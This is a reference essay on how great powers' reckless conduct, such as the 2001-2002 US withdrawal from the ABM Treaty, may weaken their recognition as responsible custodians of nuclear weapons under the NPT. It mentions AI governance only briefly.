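# How irresponsible conduct weakens great powers' claims to be custodians of dangerous technology: nuclear weapons and AI

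## The great powers' claim to be responsible custodians

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states, and nearly every other country has promised under it never to acquire nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a reference guide for diplomats from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally disputed. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

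The five could defend this arrangement by pointing only to their power or to having built the weapons first, but in public they also say that they handle the weapons responsibly and that this makes international order safer. This argument is the stewardship claim. A state that makes it presents itself as a custodian, which holds a dangerous technology and asks others to trust it to do so on everyone's behalf. Other governments can grant or refuse recognition, which is acceptance that the custodian is entitled to its role. They show their choice through what they say, sign and comply with.

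Great powers have sometimes made their claim to be responsible custodians harder to believe by leaving arms control treaties, threatening nuclear use, and renewing or enlarging their arsenals. Other states have cited this conduct against them. For nuclear weapons, it is an open question whether a great power that behaves this way loses its recognition as a custodian. The same question may come to matter for artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China build most of the leading systems. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, notes that diplomats have already begun to discuss what counts as responsible state conduct in AI.

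### What each side gave up

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. The definition does not depend on conduct, so a nuclear-weapon state that behaves badly keeps its legal status, though other states may stop believing that it deserves the privileges that come with that status.

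The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the most. Under Article II they may not make nuclear weapons, receive them from anyone else or acquire them in any other way. Under Article III they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states accepted no such inspection duty. They promised in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them, but this was a small concession, since it also protected their own position. All parties kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and agreed to share equipment and knowledge for it. The nuclear-weapon states also secured a veto over amendments to the treaty.

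In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states mainly received Article VI. It obliges each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. Because the article sets no deadline for disarmament and uses the verb "pursue", a nuclear-weapon state can argue that it has kept its word as long as it has negotiated honestly, whatever the result. Although Article VI applies to every party, *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics* (Considine and Souter, 2021) reports that governments in practice treat it as a particular responsibility of the nuclear-weapon states, and that many non-nuclear-weapon states say the five are failing to meet it.

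The five nuclear-weapon states have agreed to language that comes close to describing the treaty as an exchange of promises. The Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000) contains a passage, adopted by consensus that year, stating that most countries renounced nuclear weapons "in the context, inter alia," of the nuclear-weapon states' own legally binding commitments to disarm. "Inter alia" ("among other things") is a real qualification, because states had other reasons to sign, such as keeping the bomb out of their neighbours' hands. Still, the passage makes it difficult for a custodian to argue that its own disarmament was never part of the deal.

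### How the promise became more specific

The NPT was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years from when it took effect in 1970. Article X required a conference at that point, where a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. This gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage, because they could have chosen short renewals and made each one depend on progress towards disarmament.

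They gave up that leverage in May 1995, when the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) extended the treaty indefinitely. It did so without a vote, as part of what the Acronym Institute (1995), a disarmament research group, called a politically binding package. The package included a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years and a set of principles with a programme of action. Negotiators were to finish a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and the nuclear-weapon states were to exercise "utmost restraint" until it came into force. Talks on banning the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, were to start immediately. The nuclear-weapon states also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons globally, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Non-aligned countries had wanted a timetable for elimination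 but did not get one.

China carried out a nuclear test four days after the May 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and another in August. In June France announced a new series of up to eight tests, and it carried out the first in September. China said it would stop once a test ban was in force, and France said it needed the data from its tests before it could sign one. Even so, testing so soon is hard to reconcile with the "utmost restraint" the conference had called for, and the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer respond by letting the treaty lapse.

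The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal judicial body, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote deciding, the judges found that threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that states must not only negotiate honestly on complete nuclear disarmament but also "bring to a conclusion" those talks. In their reasoning, they described Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obligation "to achieve a precise result", which goes beyond a duty to behave in a certain way.

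That reading leaves states little room to rely on the verb "pursue." In the Court's view, a state that negotiates for decades without disarming has not yet done what it promised. But the finding came in an advisory opinion, a form of legal advice to the General Assembly, and the Court set no date for disarmament. The opinion also helped the custodians' case, because the judges found, by eleven votes to three, that existing law contained no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

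In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out the general promise in Article VI, listed in the NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document*. The best known is the sixth, in which the nuclear-weapon states give an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) had pushed for it, and observers saw the outcome as a triumph for the non-nuclear-weapon states, according to the Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The five nuclear-weapon states were anxious to calm the others' frustration, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document*, but they did not agree to a time frame.

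Several of the other steps matter more for judging particular conduct, because they are concrete enough for a state to break:

- Cuts in nuclear arms should be irreversible (step 5).
- The United States and Russia should preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, their agreement limiting missile defences, as a "cornerstone of strategic stability" (step 7).
- The nuclear-weapon states should make further efforts to reduce their arsenals, be more open about them, and give nuclear weapons a "diminishing role" in their security policies (step 9).

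A government objecting to a treaty withdrawal, a nuclear threat or a larger arsenal can therefore quote the custodians' own words back to them.

In *The Nature of Nuclear Disarmament Obligations and the Relative Responsibilities*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) counted no more than four of the thirteen steps as implemented. The American commentator Frank Miller, whom they quote, defended the five nuclear-weapon states, replying that they had been steadily cutting their forces while North Korea built a bomb and Iran came close to one. On this view, the five states' arsenals do not drive proliferation, and complaints about Article VI miss the real danger.

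Perkovich and Acton reply that the North Korean and Iranian cases do not show disarmament to be useless against determined proliferators, since both countries began their secret efforts before American and Soviet disarmament got seriously under way. Their main argument, though, is about the other NPT members. Most of them do not want nuclear weapons, but enforcing the treaty requires their help, and they are less willing to give it when the nuclear-weapon states appear to plan on keeping their weapons for good. From the standpoint of fairness, they write, "zero is the issue," because reductions are welcome but leave the monopoly in place if they stop short of zero. If they are right, being recognized as responsible custodians has practical value for the nuclear-weapon states, because they need cooperation they cannot easily compel.

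The parties agreed one more plan of action, in 2010. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without a substantive outcome document.

### Why a custodian needs other states' acceptance

The theory behind the stewardship claim comes largely from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations. Bull thought of states as forming a society with shared rules and practices, in which the great powers had a special place. *How Great is Britain?* (Morris, 2011) summarises his test for a great power. The state must have military strength of the first rank, and both others and its own leaders and people must recognise it as having certain special rights and duties.

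Bull called great powers in this role "responsible managers". He thought they could serve international order by managing their relations with one another, for example by preserving a balance of power, and by using their power over smaller countries. In return, he expected them to take other states' interests into account in their policies and to treat preserving order as one of their own interests. Considine and Souter stress Bull's condition that the role should always be open to challenge if the great powers do not fulfil their special responsibilities.

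By 1980 Bull had come to doubt that the superpowers were fulfilling their responsibilities. He published an article on the United States and the Soviet Union titled "The Great Irresponsibles?", a phrase that has since been used without the question mark. His criticism carries some weight because he did not oppose great-power privilege, and his account of international order relied on great powers to manage it. He objected only to how these two states were doing the job.

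An essay published by E-International Relations argues that once Bull allows great powers to exploit their superior strength over lesser states, his international society becomes hard to distinguish from a ranking by material power. This makes recognition hard to observe. A small country that goes along with a great power may believe that the great power is entitled to lead, or it may just see no alternative, and the two can look the same from the outside.

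Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors developed the idea further in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), a book about nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. In a passage that Spilman and colleagues quote, they define special responsibilities as "a differentiated set of obligations" for managing collective problems among states that are formally equal but unequal in capability. International law treats Fiji and the United States as equals, for example, although the United States can do far more to curb or worsen nuclear proliferation. Giving the stronger state extra duties, and the privileges attached to them, is a way to recognize its greater power while preserving formal equality.

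This is why a state cannot simply assert such a role. If states are equals in law, none has the standing to promote itself above the rest. A government that announces its own special responsibility has told others only what it wants to do and perhaps what it can do. The announcement becomes a role when others accept it, which also gives them a standard to hold the stronger state to. Bukovansky and co-authors therefore do not regard special responsibilities as a mere reflection of power, since the allocation of duties can reshape a great power's position as well as strengthen it.

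India's experience illustrates the difference between having nuclear weapons and being accepted as their custodian. In 2000, the NPT parties deplored the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had conducted in 1998 and declared that the tests did not confer "any special status whatsoever", according to the Arms Control Association's text of that year's document. In 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on civil nuclear cooperation, Bush declared India to be a responsible nuclear state. India had the bomb on both occasions, but by 2005 the United States, the most powerful custodian, was willing to vouch for it. This recognition came from only one state and did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

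### Walker's standard and his warning

Bull's theory applies to great powers in general. In 2010 William Walker, another international relations scholar, asked what responsibility would require of a state with nuclear weapons, and called his answer "responsible nuclear sovereignty". He drew on the wider idea that a state must meet certain basic standards to enjoy full sovereignty.

Considine and Souter describe the range of opinion that Walker set out. It runs from the view that a state's main responsibility is to protect its own citizens, by nuclear deterrence if necessary, to the view that every state has a paramount responsibility to abolish nuclear weapons. Walker identified an intermediate position, in which custodians may protect themselves but must use nuclear weapons "politically and militarily with the utmost restraint". They also have an exceptional duty of care over their arsenals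 and must work to create the conditions in which they and others can disarm safely. Walker and Nicholas Wheeler later added that custodians need strong internal governance, arguing that a weak state may be unable to keep its weapons secure.

A custodian can accept only the easier parts of the standard, guarding its warheads well and avoiding reckless threats while intending to keep the warheads forever. Walker found it "disconcerting" that good behaviour might become partly a "pretext for not crossing the threshold into disarmament", and he compared states that use it this way to alcoholics who resist demands to give up drinking by saying they have it under control. A 2017 BASIC roundtable report also warned that states could adopt the phrase to justify keeping well-managed stockpiles.

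A custodian can therefore fail either by behaving recklessly or by making no move towards giving the weapons up, even if its conduct is otherwise impeccable. States that care mostly about stability will object to recklessness, while those that care mostly about Article VI may object just as strongly to a permanent arsenal, however well managed. Others hold that custody was never legitimate.

### How custodians make the claim

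American officials spoke about nuclear responsibility before the NPT existed. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, warned President Truman that leading the development of the atomic bomb had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us". In Prague in 2009, President Barack Obama said that the United States, as "the only nuclear power to have used a nuclear weapon", had "a moral responsibility to act" towards disarmament.

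The Prague speech is a strong version of the stewardship claim because it ties American leadership to disarmament, the duty that the non-nuclear-weapon states care about. It also gave those states a standard by which to judge later American conduct. But the policy that followed had a somewhat different emphasis. According to Considine and Souter, the Obama administration's talk of responsibility centred on securing nuclear material and keeping it away from terrorists. That work is valuable, but a country can do it without giving up any warheads.

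The other example is *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the NPT review conference in July 2022. Spilman and colleagues describe it as an attempt to promote discussion of such practices. The title refers to how states should behave while they have nuclear weapons, whereas Obama had spoken of a duty to move away from them. In January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states had jointly called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and by July three of the five were proposing principles without Russia or China. Publishing a set of responsible practices lets the sponsors claim the role of custodian for themselves and distinguish themselves from a custodian they consider irresponsible.

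Custodians have tended to pick standards they can meet. Britain has pointed to its small arsenal and its single nuclear weapon system, China to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and the United States to its careful management of fissile material. India, outside the NPT, stresses its record of not spreading the technology. The scholar Jan Ruzicka has observed that responsibility has so many meanings that almost any state can claim to behave responsibly. BASIC has discouraged British officials from using the phrase "responsible nuclear weapon state" because it polarises discussion.

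If nearly everyone can make the claim, then making it proves very little. The more useful evidence lies in how other states respond.

### Three levels of refusal

States that object to a custodian's conduct differ in what they object to. Their refusals can be separated into three levels, a division made for this reference and not taken from Bull, Walker, or Bukovansky and co-authors.

| Level of refusal | What the objecting state holds | What it might do as a result |
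|---|---|---|
| Censure of an act | The custodian did something wrong and should return to its duties | Condemn the act or vote against it, while still looking to the custodian to lead |
| Denial of one state's role | This custodian is no longer a responsible one, though another may be | Shut it out of joint decisions, or take its cooperation to a different custodian |
| Denial of the role itself | Nobody can be a responsible custodian of this technology | Support a rule that binds every state alike |

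Canada's statement at the 2022 review conference is on its face censure, since it held Russia responsible for the tense security environment and for breaking consensus. Bull's phrase "the great irresponsibles" belongs to the second level because it questions whether two named powers are fit for the role of great power, without rejecting the role itself. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty), which outlaws the weapons for every party, rests on a rejection of that role.

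A government may judge one custodian differently from another. Umbrella states, the non-nuclear-weapon states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence, are especially likely to do this. They can declare an adversary unfit to hold nuclear weapons and still want their ally to keep its own.

Diplomatic language makes the levels easy to confuse. Spilman and colleagues coded every use of "responsible", "responsibility" and "responsibilities" in the publicly available statements from NPT review and preparatory meetings between 2000 and 2023. They found that states use the words to assign blame, to describe obligations, to claim or dismiss an identity as a responsible state, and to describe a manner of behaving. In 2015 speakers put much more emphasis on responsibilities that all states share, but by 2022 they were talking more about the special responsibilities of the nuclear-weapon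 states. The researchers think this was most likely because security had worsened and frustration over Article VI had grown.

That shift may reflect continued recognition of the five's role more than a loss of it. When South Korea told the five in 2022 that they should "assume their due and special responsibilities under Article VI", it was pressing them to do a job it still regarded as theirs. Nobody makes that demand of a state whose role they have stopped accepting. Complaints about special responsibilities, even angry ones, are therefore usually censure rather than a withdrawal of recognition.

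### What would count as lost recognition

For this reason, evidence that a custodian has lost recognition because of misconduct needs three parts. A state must cite the conduct, conclude something about the custodian's role as well as that the act was wrong, and then act differently, for example by signing a treaty it would not otherwise have signed, refusing a rule the custodian wants, or moving its cooperation elsewhere.

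The resistance to stronger nuclear inspections that Perkovich and Acton described in 2010 shows why all three are necessary. Non-nuclear-weapon states were reluctant to accept new safeguards and tighter limits on leaving the NPT, and the failure to carry out the thirteen steps strengthened their argument. They cited conduct, and they held back cooperation that the nuclear-weapon states wanted. But they argued that the five should catch up on their promises before asking for more. They were criticizing the five and setting a condition for cooperation, not judging any of them unfit for the role.

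A government may cite a great power's misconduct as a respectable reason for something it already wanted to do. Timing can help show whether this is the case, because a state that settled on its course before the misconduct occurred cannot have been persuaded by it. It also helps to check whether the state treats custodians differently according to how they behave. If it objects equally to all five, including those that did not commit the act in question, the act probably mattered less than the possession of nuclear weapons.

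Silence is also unreliable evidence of acceptance. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, argues that leaders who call for disarmament almost never raise it when they meet the head of a nuclear-armed state, and he infers that it is not a top priority for them. But Perkovich and Acton report that these leaders say in private that they keep quiet because they expect the more powerful side to dismiss them and do not want to put their other business at risk.

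## The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

In May 2000 the NPT parties, including the United States, agreed by consensus that the United States and Russia should preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from it. The treaty was between two nuclear-weapon states and allowed either to leave. Non-nuclear-weapon states that objected therefore had to explain why a lawful decision about a treaty they had never joined concerned them.

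### What the treaty limited

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from deploying a nationwide defence against long-range ballistic missiles or building the foundation for one, as Wade Boese explained in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), a report for the Arms Control Association. Both could build defences against short- and medium-range missiles. Each could defend two small areas against long-range missiles, reduced to one area in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site.

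Limiting defences was meant to restrain the arms race, because each superpower wanted to be sure that enough of its warheads would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets to make attacking it suicidal. Suppose a country thinks 200 warheads must get through. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the country needs 400 surviving warheads. The rival sees the larger force and expands its defence, and the cycle repeats.

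An imperfect defence can also make a country look as if it is preparing to strike first, whatever its real intentions. Such a defence could not stop an attack by thousands of warheads, but it might cope with the few that an enemy had left after being struck first. The treaty kept both sides exposed, which removed one reason to add warheads and made it easier to negotiate limits on them. Critics thought this was a terrible bargain. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, welcomed the end of a policy that "intentionally leaves its own people defenseless to missile attack".

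If the reasoning is right, other countries also had a stake in the treaty. Larger American and Russian arsenals would make everyone less safe and delay the disarmament promised in Article VI. China had a more direct interest, because a limited American defence would have the best chance of stopping a small arsenal like its own.

### The votes at the United Nations

By the late 1990s the United States was planning a national missile defence, and in 1999 Russia, Belarus and China took the matter to the UN General Assembly. A Russian diplomat told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "a delusion" to treat preserving the treaty as "a purely bilateral affair", according to the Acronym Institute. The American delegation tried to get the sponsors to withdraw their draft resolution, but they refused, and the Assembly voted on versions of it three years in a row. In each, the Assembly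 called on the two parties to comply fully with the treaty and to refrain from deploying nationwide defences.

| Date of vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1999 | 80 | 4 | 68 | United States, Israel, Albania, Micronesia |
| 20 November 2000 | 88 | 5 | 66 | United States, Israel, Albania, Micronesia, Honduras |
| 29 November 2001 | 82 | 5 | 62 | United States, Israel, Albania, Micronesia, Benin (by mistake) |

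The votes of individual countries are more revealing than the totals. They are listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Calls for Strict Compliance with 1972 ABM Treaty* (1999), the UN General Assembly's *Preservation of and compliance with the Treaty* (2000) and a United Nations press release on the 2001 session. Russia, China and most non-aligned countries voted in favour each time. Nearly all of America's allies abstained, including Britain, Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia. France voted in favour twice and then abstained in 2001, leaving Ireland as the only European Union member in favour.

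The New Agenda Coalition, which had pushed hardest for the disarmament commitments of 2000, split the same way every year over the Russian-sponsored text on the ABM Treaty. Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa voted in favour, while Brazil, New Zealand and Sweden abstained.

Small changes in the totals mean little. Honduras voted yes, then no, then yes again, and Benin's representative explained in 2001 that he had meant to vote in favour but had voted otherwise by mistake. Venezuela, however, changed its vote deliberately. After abstaining twice, it voted yes in 2001 because of the uncertainty about the treaty's future, and its representative called the treaty a pillar of the international disarmament architecture.

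The Acronym Institute's *UN First Committee Report* (2001) records explanations from states that abstained. Germany, speaking for almost 30 European countries and Canada, acknowledged that the treaty had contributed to strategic stability but said they had abstained because the resolution lacked "the support of both Treaty parties". Chile abstained in the hope that the United States and Russia would reach an accommodation, though it was worried about missile defences, especially any in outer space. Sweden shared the concern about unilateral action but thought the "overriding preoccupation with strategic stability" belonged to the Cold War and should not dictate disarmament policy.

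On the other side, Tajikistan argued that the health of the treaty mattered to "every nation, small and large". Iran said that the treaty's fate should not depend on only two countries. The United States replied that questions about the treaty were for its parties to settle. Germany came close to accepting this, since it made other countries' support conditional on agreement between Washington and Moscow.

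Some governments had spoken more plainly outside the Assembly. In early 2001 the Swedish foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called on the United States to consider the consequences for disarmament and "to refrain from pursuing this project", in a statement that the Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American think tank, collected with others. The Canadian foreign minister, John Manley, and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, did not ask the United States to stop. Manley said that if Bush could persuade the Russians and the Chinese, he could persuade Canada. Schröder said that differences over missile defence were "not the decisive factor" in relations with Washington.

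### How the United States left

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. A contributor to *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a discussion published by the American Society of International Law, observed that each party appeared free to decide for itself whether these conditions had arisen. There was no procedure for reviewing the decision.

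Bush invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause on 13 December 2001, two weeks after the Assembly's last vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces both his speech and the formal note, which went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Bush argued that the treaty was made for a world that no longer existed, in which two hostile superpowers kept thousands of weapons aimed at each other. He said the attacks of 11 September had shown that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states". In the note, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles since 1972, and said that some of those seeking such weapons were clearly willing to use them against Americans.

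The argument that withdrawal was urgent was weaker than the argument that relations with Russia had changed. The September attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, objected that the technologies the treaty prohibited were "mere concepts that are years away" and that terrorists were more likely to attack by plane or ship. Withdrawal did give the Pentagon some immediate freedom, for instance to test a ship-based radar against long-range targets. But according to Boese, the treaty would have allowed even the missile silos the Pentagon was about to build in Alaska if they were strictly for testing.

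Two days before the withdrawal took effect, 31 members of the House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued Bush, arguing that a president cannot end a treaty without congressional consent. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2002 without deciding that question. Nobody brought a comparable challenge under international law, where the American position was much stronger because the treaty expressly provided for withdrawal.

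### Russia's mild reaction and the end of START II

President Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russian security, since Russia could overcome missile defences. He also disclosed that Washington had pressed Russia to leave the treaty jointly and that Russia had declined, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*. He warned against leaving a "legal vacuum" and asked for a binding agreement on further cuts.

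The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to no more than 3,500. It would also have banned land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads, which President George H. W. Bush had called "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". Such missiles give an enemy a reason to strike first, because destroying one missile eliminates several warheads.

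Russia had linked START II to the ABM Treaty. When it ratified START II in May 2000, it made the treaty's entry into force depend on American approval of a package of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty. It also reserved the right to withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. In its statement of 14 June 2002, printed in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), Russia complained that the United States had refused to ratify both START II and the 1997 understandings. This was not quite fair, since the Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996 and only the later package was still unapproved.

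Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement "more symbolic than substantive". START II had never entered into force, and many Russian politicians disliked it because Russia relied more heavily than the United States on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Abandoning START II let Russia keep ageing multiple-warhead missiles in service, which was cheaper than building new single-warhead ones.

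Bush and Putin had already signed a replacement for START II's warhead limit on 24 May 2002. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, committed each country to deploy no more than 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. This limit was well below START II's, though the two treaties counted warheads differently. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the planned American cuts would eliminate roughly 60 or 70 percent of the existing force. He also argued that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had not set off an arms race, because Russia would hardly have proposed going as low as 1,500 warheads if it felt threatened.

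This is a substantial defence of the United States. Judged by the number of deployed warheads over the following decade, the exit did little damage, and the worst predictions of an immediate arms race were wrong. But the Moscow Treaty did not ban multiple warheads, had no verification measures of its own and did not require the two countries to destroy the warheads they took off missiles. Its limit applied only on the day the treaty was due to expire. The treaty did not meet the standard Sweden had set in 2001 when it asked for "verifiable, transparent and irreversible" cuts, as the NPT parties had in 2000.

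Russia's restraint is also weaker evidence of approval than Powell suggested. Boese attributes it partly to Putin's wish for closer ties with Washington and partly to a belief that American missile defences were a long way off. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov called the defences "virtual". In a speech in March 2018, when relations were much worse, Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as a response to the American withdrawal. The speech does not prove that the withdrawal caused the programmes, since Russia may have wanted the weapons anyway.

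### What other governments said afterwards

New Zealand was among the sharper critics. Its disarmament minister, Matt Robson, called the withdrawal "a backward step" in the headline of a statement, and said he feared a new form of arms race "on earth and in space". He conceded that the ABM Treaty had been an imperfect instrument for disarmament. He urged all the nuclear powers to strengthen the NPT, which in his view required them to abolish their arsenals, and promised that New Zealand would keep telling them its views.

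Lindh repeated Sweden's warning about an arms race and asked the United States to keep consulting until it reached "a joint solution". In the same statement, she also rebuked China for how it was using the American plans. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, noted the decision "with regret" and asked all states to explore new binding and irreversible measures.

American allies said less about the withdrawal. France took note of the decision and restated its wish for binding international rules. Germany hoped it would lead to further arms cuts. NATO avoided judging it because its members disagreed. According to *Mixed Reactions to U.S. ABM Pullout*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, France and Germany had tried to keep Bush in the treaty, while Britain, Italy and Spain were more supportive of his plans.

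By June 2002, Boese wrote, the treaty's demise "met largely with silence". One likely reason is that many governments had deferred to the two parties. Canada said that Russian and Chinese consent would satisfy it, and the states that Germany spoke for asked for an agreement between Washington and Moscow. After Putin said that Russia was safe and signed a new treaty with Bush, any government objecting on Russia's behalf would have sounded more alarmed than Russia did.

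### Why it could count as a broken promise

The objectors had a better argument than concern for Russia, because the United States had by then made a commitment on the ABM Treaty to the other NPT parties as well. In 2000 it joined their consensus on the thirteen steps, the seventh of which called for START II to enter into force early, for a START III treaty to follow, and for the ABM Treaty to be preserved as a basis for further reductions. Within two days in June 2002, it became impossible to bring START II into force or preserve the ABM Treaty, and the United States and Russia never concluded START III.

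A non-nuclear-weapon state could therefore say that the United States had broken a promise to all the NPT parties for its own reasons. The complaint was more serious because the non-nuclear-weapon states had given up their main leverage in 1995, when they extended the NPT indefinitely.

Washington could point out that a review conference cannot amend the treaty it reviews, and that the 2000 document contained no penalty for failing to carry out a step. The seventh step also ended with the phrase "in accordance with its provisions", and the ABM Treaty's provisions included the right to withdraw. That last point is clever but not very convincing, since the step called for preserving the treaty, and leaving a treaty does not normally preserve it. A better American argument was that the step was meant to reduce the number of offensive weapons, and that the Moscow Treaty was doing so by other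 means.

### The failed review conference of 2005

The dispute over the ABM Treaty became part of a larger one about whether the commitments of 2000 still counted. At the preparatory meetings for the next review conference, American diplomats said that the United States no longer supported all thirteen steps. The Bush administration rejected the step on the ABM Treaty and the one calling for the 1996 test ban treaty to enter into force. It regarded the 2000 document as a political statement of its time, which a later government could reconsider. Non-aligned and New Agenda states replied that commitments made by consensus stood until the parties had carried them out. If every new administration could discard them, there would be little point in negotiating another set.

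The conference opened in New York on 2 May 2005 but did not agree on an agenda until 11 May. The United States resisted wording that would tie the review to the outcome of the 2000 conference, while Egypt and other non-aligned states insisted on recognizing what earlier conferences had agreed. Arguments about how to organize the committees took about a week more. The four-week meeting ended on 27 May without agreement on substance.

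Several other disputes would have made agreement difficult even if the thirteen steps had never existed:

- Iran had concealed parts of its nuclear programme for years. The United States wanted the conference to focus on such violations, and Iran resisted any text that singled it out.
- North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and the parties disagreed about whether and how to make leaving harder.
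- Egypt wanted progress on a 1995 resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, a demand directed mainly at Israel.

The conference worked by consensus, so any one of these quarrels could have blocked a final document. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the failure was due to the fight over the thirteen steps, although that fight clearly took up much of the time. The ABM exit accounted for only part of that fight's share, because the administration would have opposed the step on the test ban and disliked the list as a whole even if the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty.

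At the next conference, in 2010, the parties reaffirmed that the steps agreed in 2000 remained valid and adopted a new action plan, even though nobody had revived the ABM Treaty. The United States had changed its position under President Obama, and Egypt had secured a promise of a conference on the Middle East. This suggests that other states cared more about whether Washington accepted the commitments in general than about restoring the treaty it had left.

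North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT raises the separate possibility that the United States had set a bad example. Article X of the treaty has an exit clause almost identical to the one Bush used, including the phrases "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", though it requires only three months' notice. The similarity made it awkward for Washington to object to North Korea's exit barely a year later. But North Korea did not need the American example to know about the clause. It had first announced that it was leaving the NPT in 1993, and suspended that decision a day before it took effect.

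### Doyle's charge of subversion or breach

Thomas Doyle, a political scientist at Texas State University, took the complaint further than the governments did. In *Moral and Political Necessities for Nuclear Disarmament* (2015), he examined the demand that the nuclear-weapon states meet their commitments under Article VI of the NPT. In *A Moral Argument for the Mass Defection of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2017), he argued that the conduct of those states since 2001 may amount to subversion or even material breach of the treaty. On this view, non-nuclear-weapon states could have moral grounds to leave it together.

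The charges of material breach and subversion need different evidence. Material breach is a legal term, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as repudiating a treaty without legal justification, or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Subversion is a looser accusation. A state might subvert a treaty by remaining a party while making its promises ineffective in practice.

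The ABM withdrawal is weak evidence of a material breach of the NPT. It was a lawful withdrawal from a different treaty, and it broke no article of the NPT directly. The legal case would require arguing that the thirteen steps show what Article VI requires, and that abandoning one of them without an adequate substitute shows a lack of good faith. The Moscow Treaty seriously weakens this argument because the United States was negotiating nuclear reductions with Russia in the same months that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion helps Doyle more, but because there is no deadline for disarmament, it is hard to say when slow progress became a violation.

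Subversion is easier to argue. By 2005 the United States had left the ABM Treaty, declined to ratify the test ban and disowned part of a list it had helped to agree. Each decision was lawful, but together they left the non-nuclear-weapon states with binding duties in exchange for promises that a new American president could drop. This is a good reason to doubt the value of further promises, even if no one broke the law.

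It is less clear that the charge applies to all five nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China sponsored the resolutions to save the ABM Treaty, and France voted for them twice. The withdrawal can support a case against the United States, but a case against all five needs evidence about the other four, such as the growth or renewal of their arsenals.

Mass departure from the NPT could also hurt many of the states it is supposed to help, because the treaty protects them from one another as well as from the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt, for example, has an interest in keeping Iran and Saudi Arabia non-nuclear whatever Washington does about disarmament. If the non-nuclear-weapon states left to punish the custodians without first agreeing on another binding promise not to acquire the weapons, they would lose that protection.

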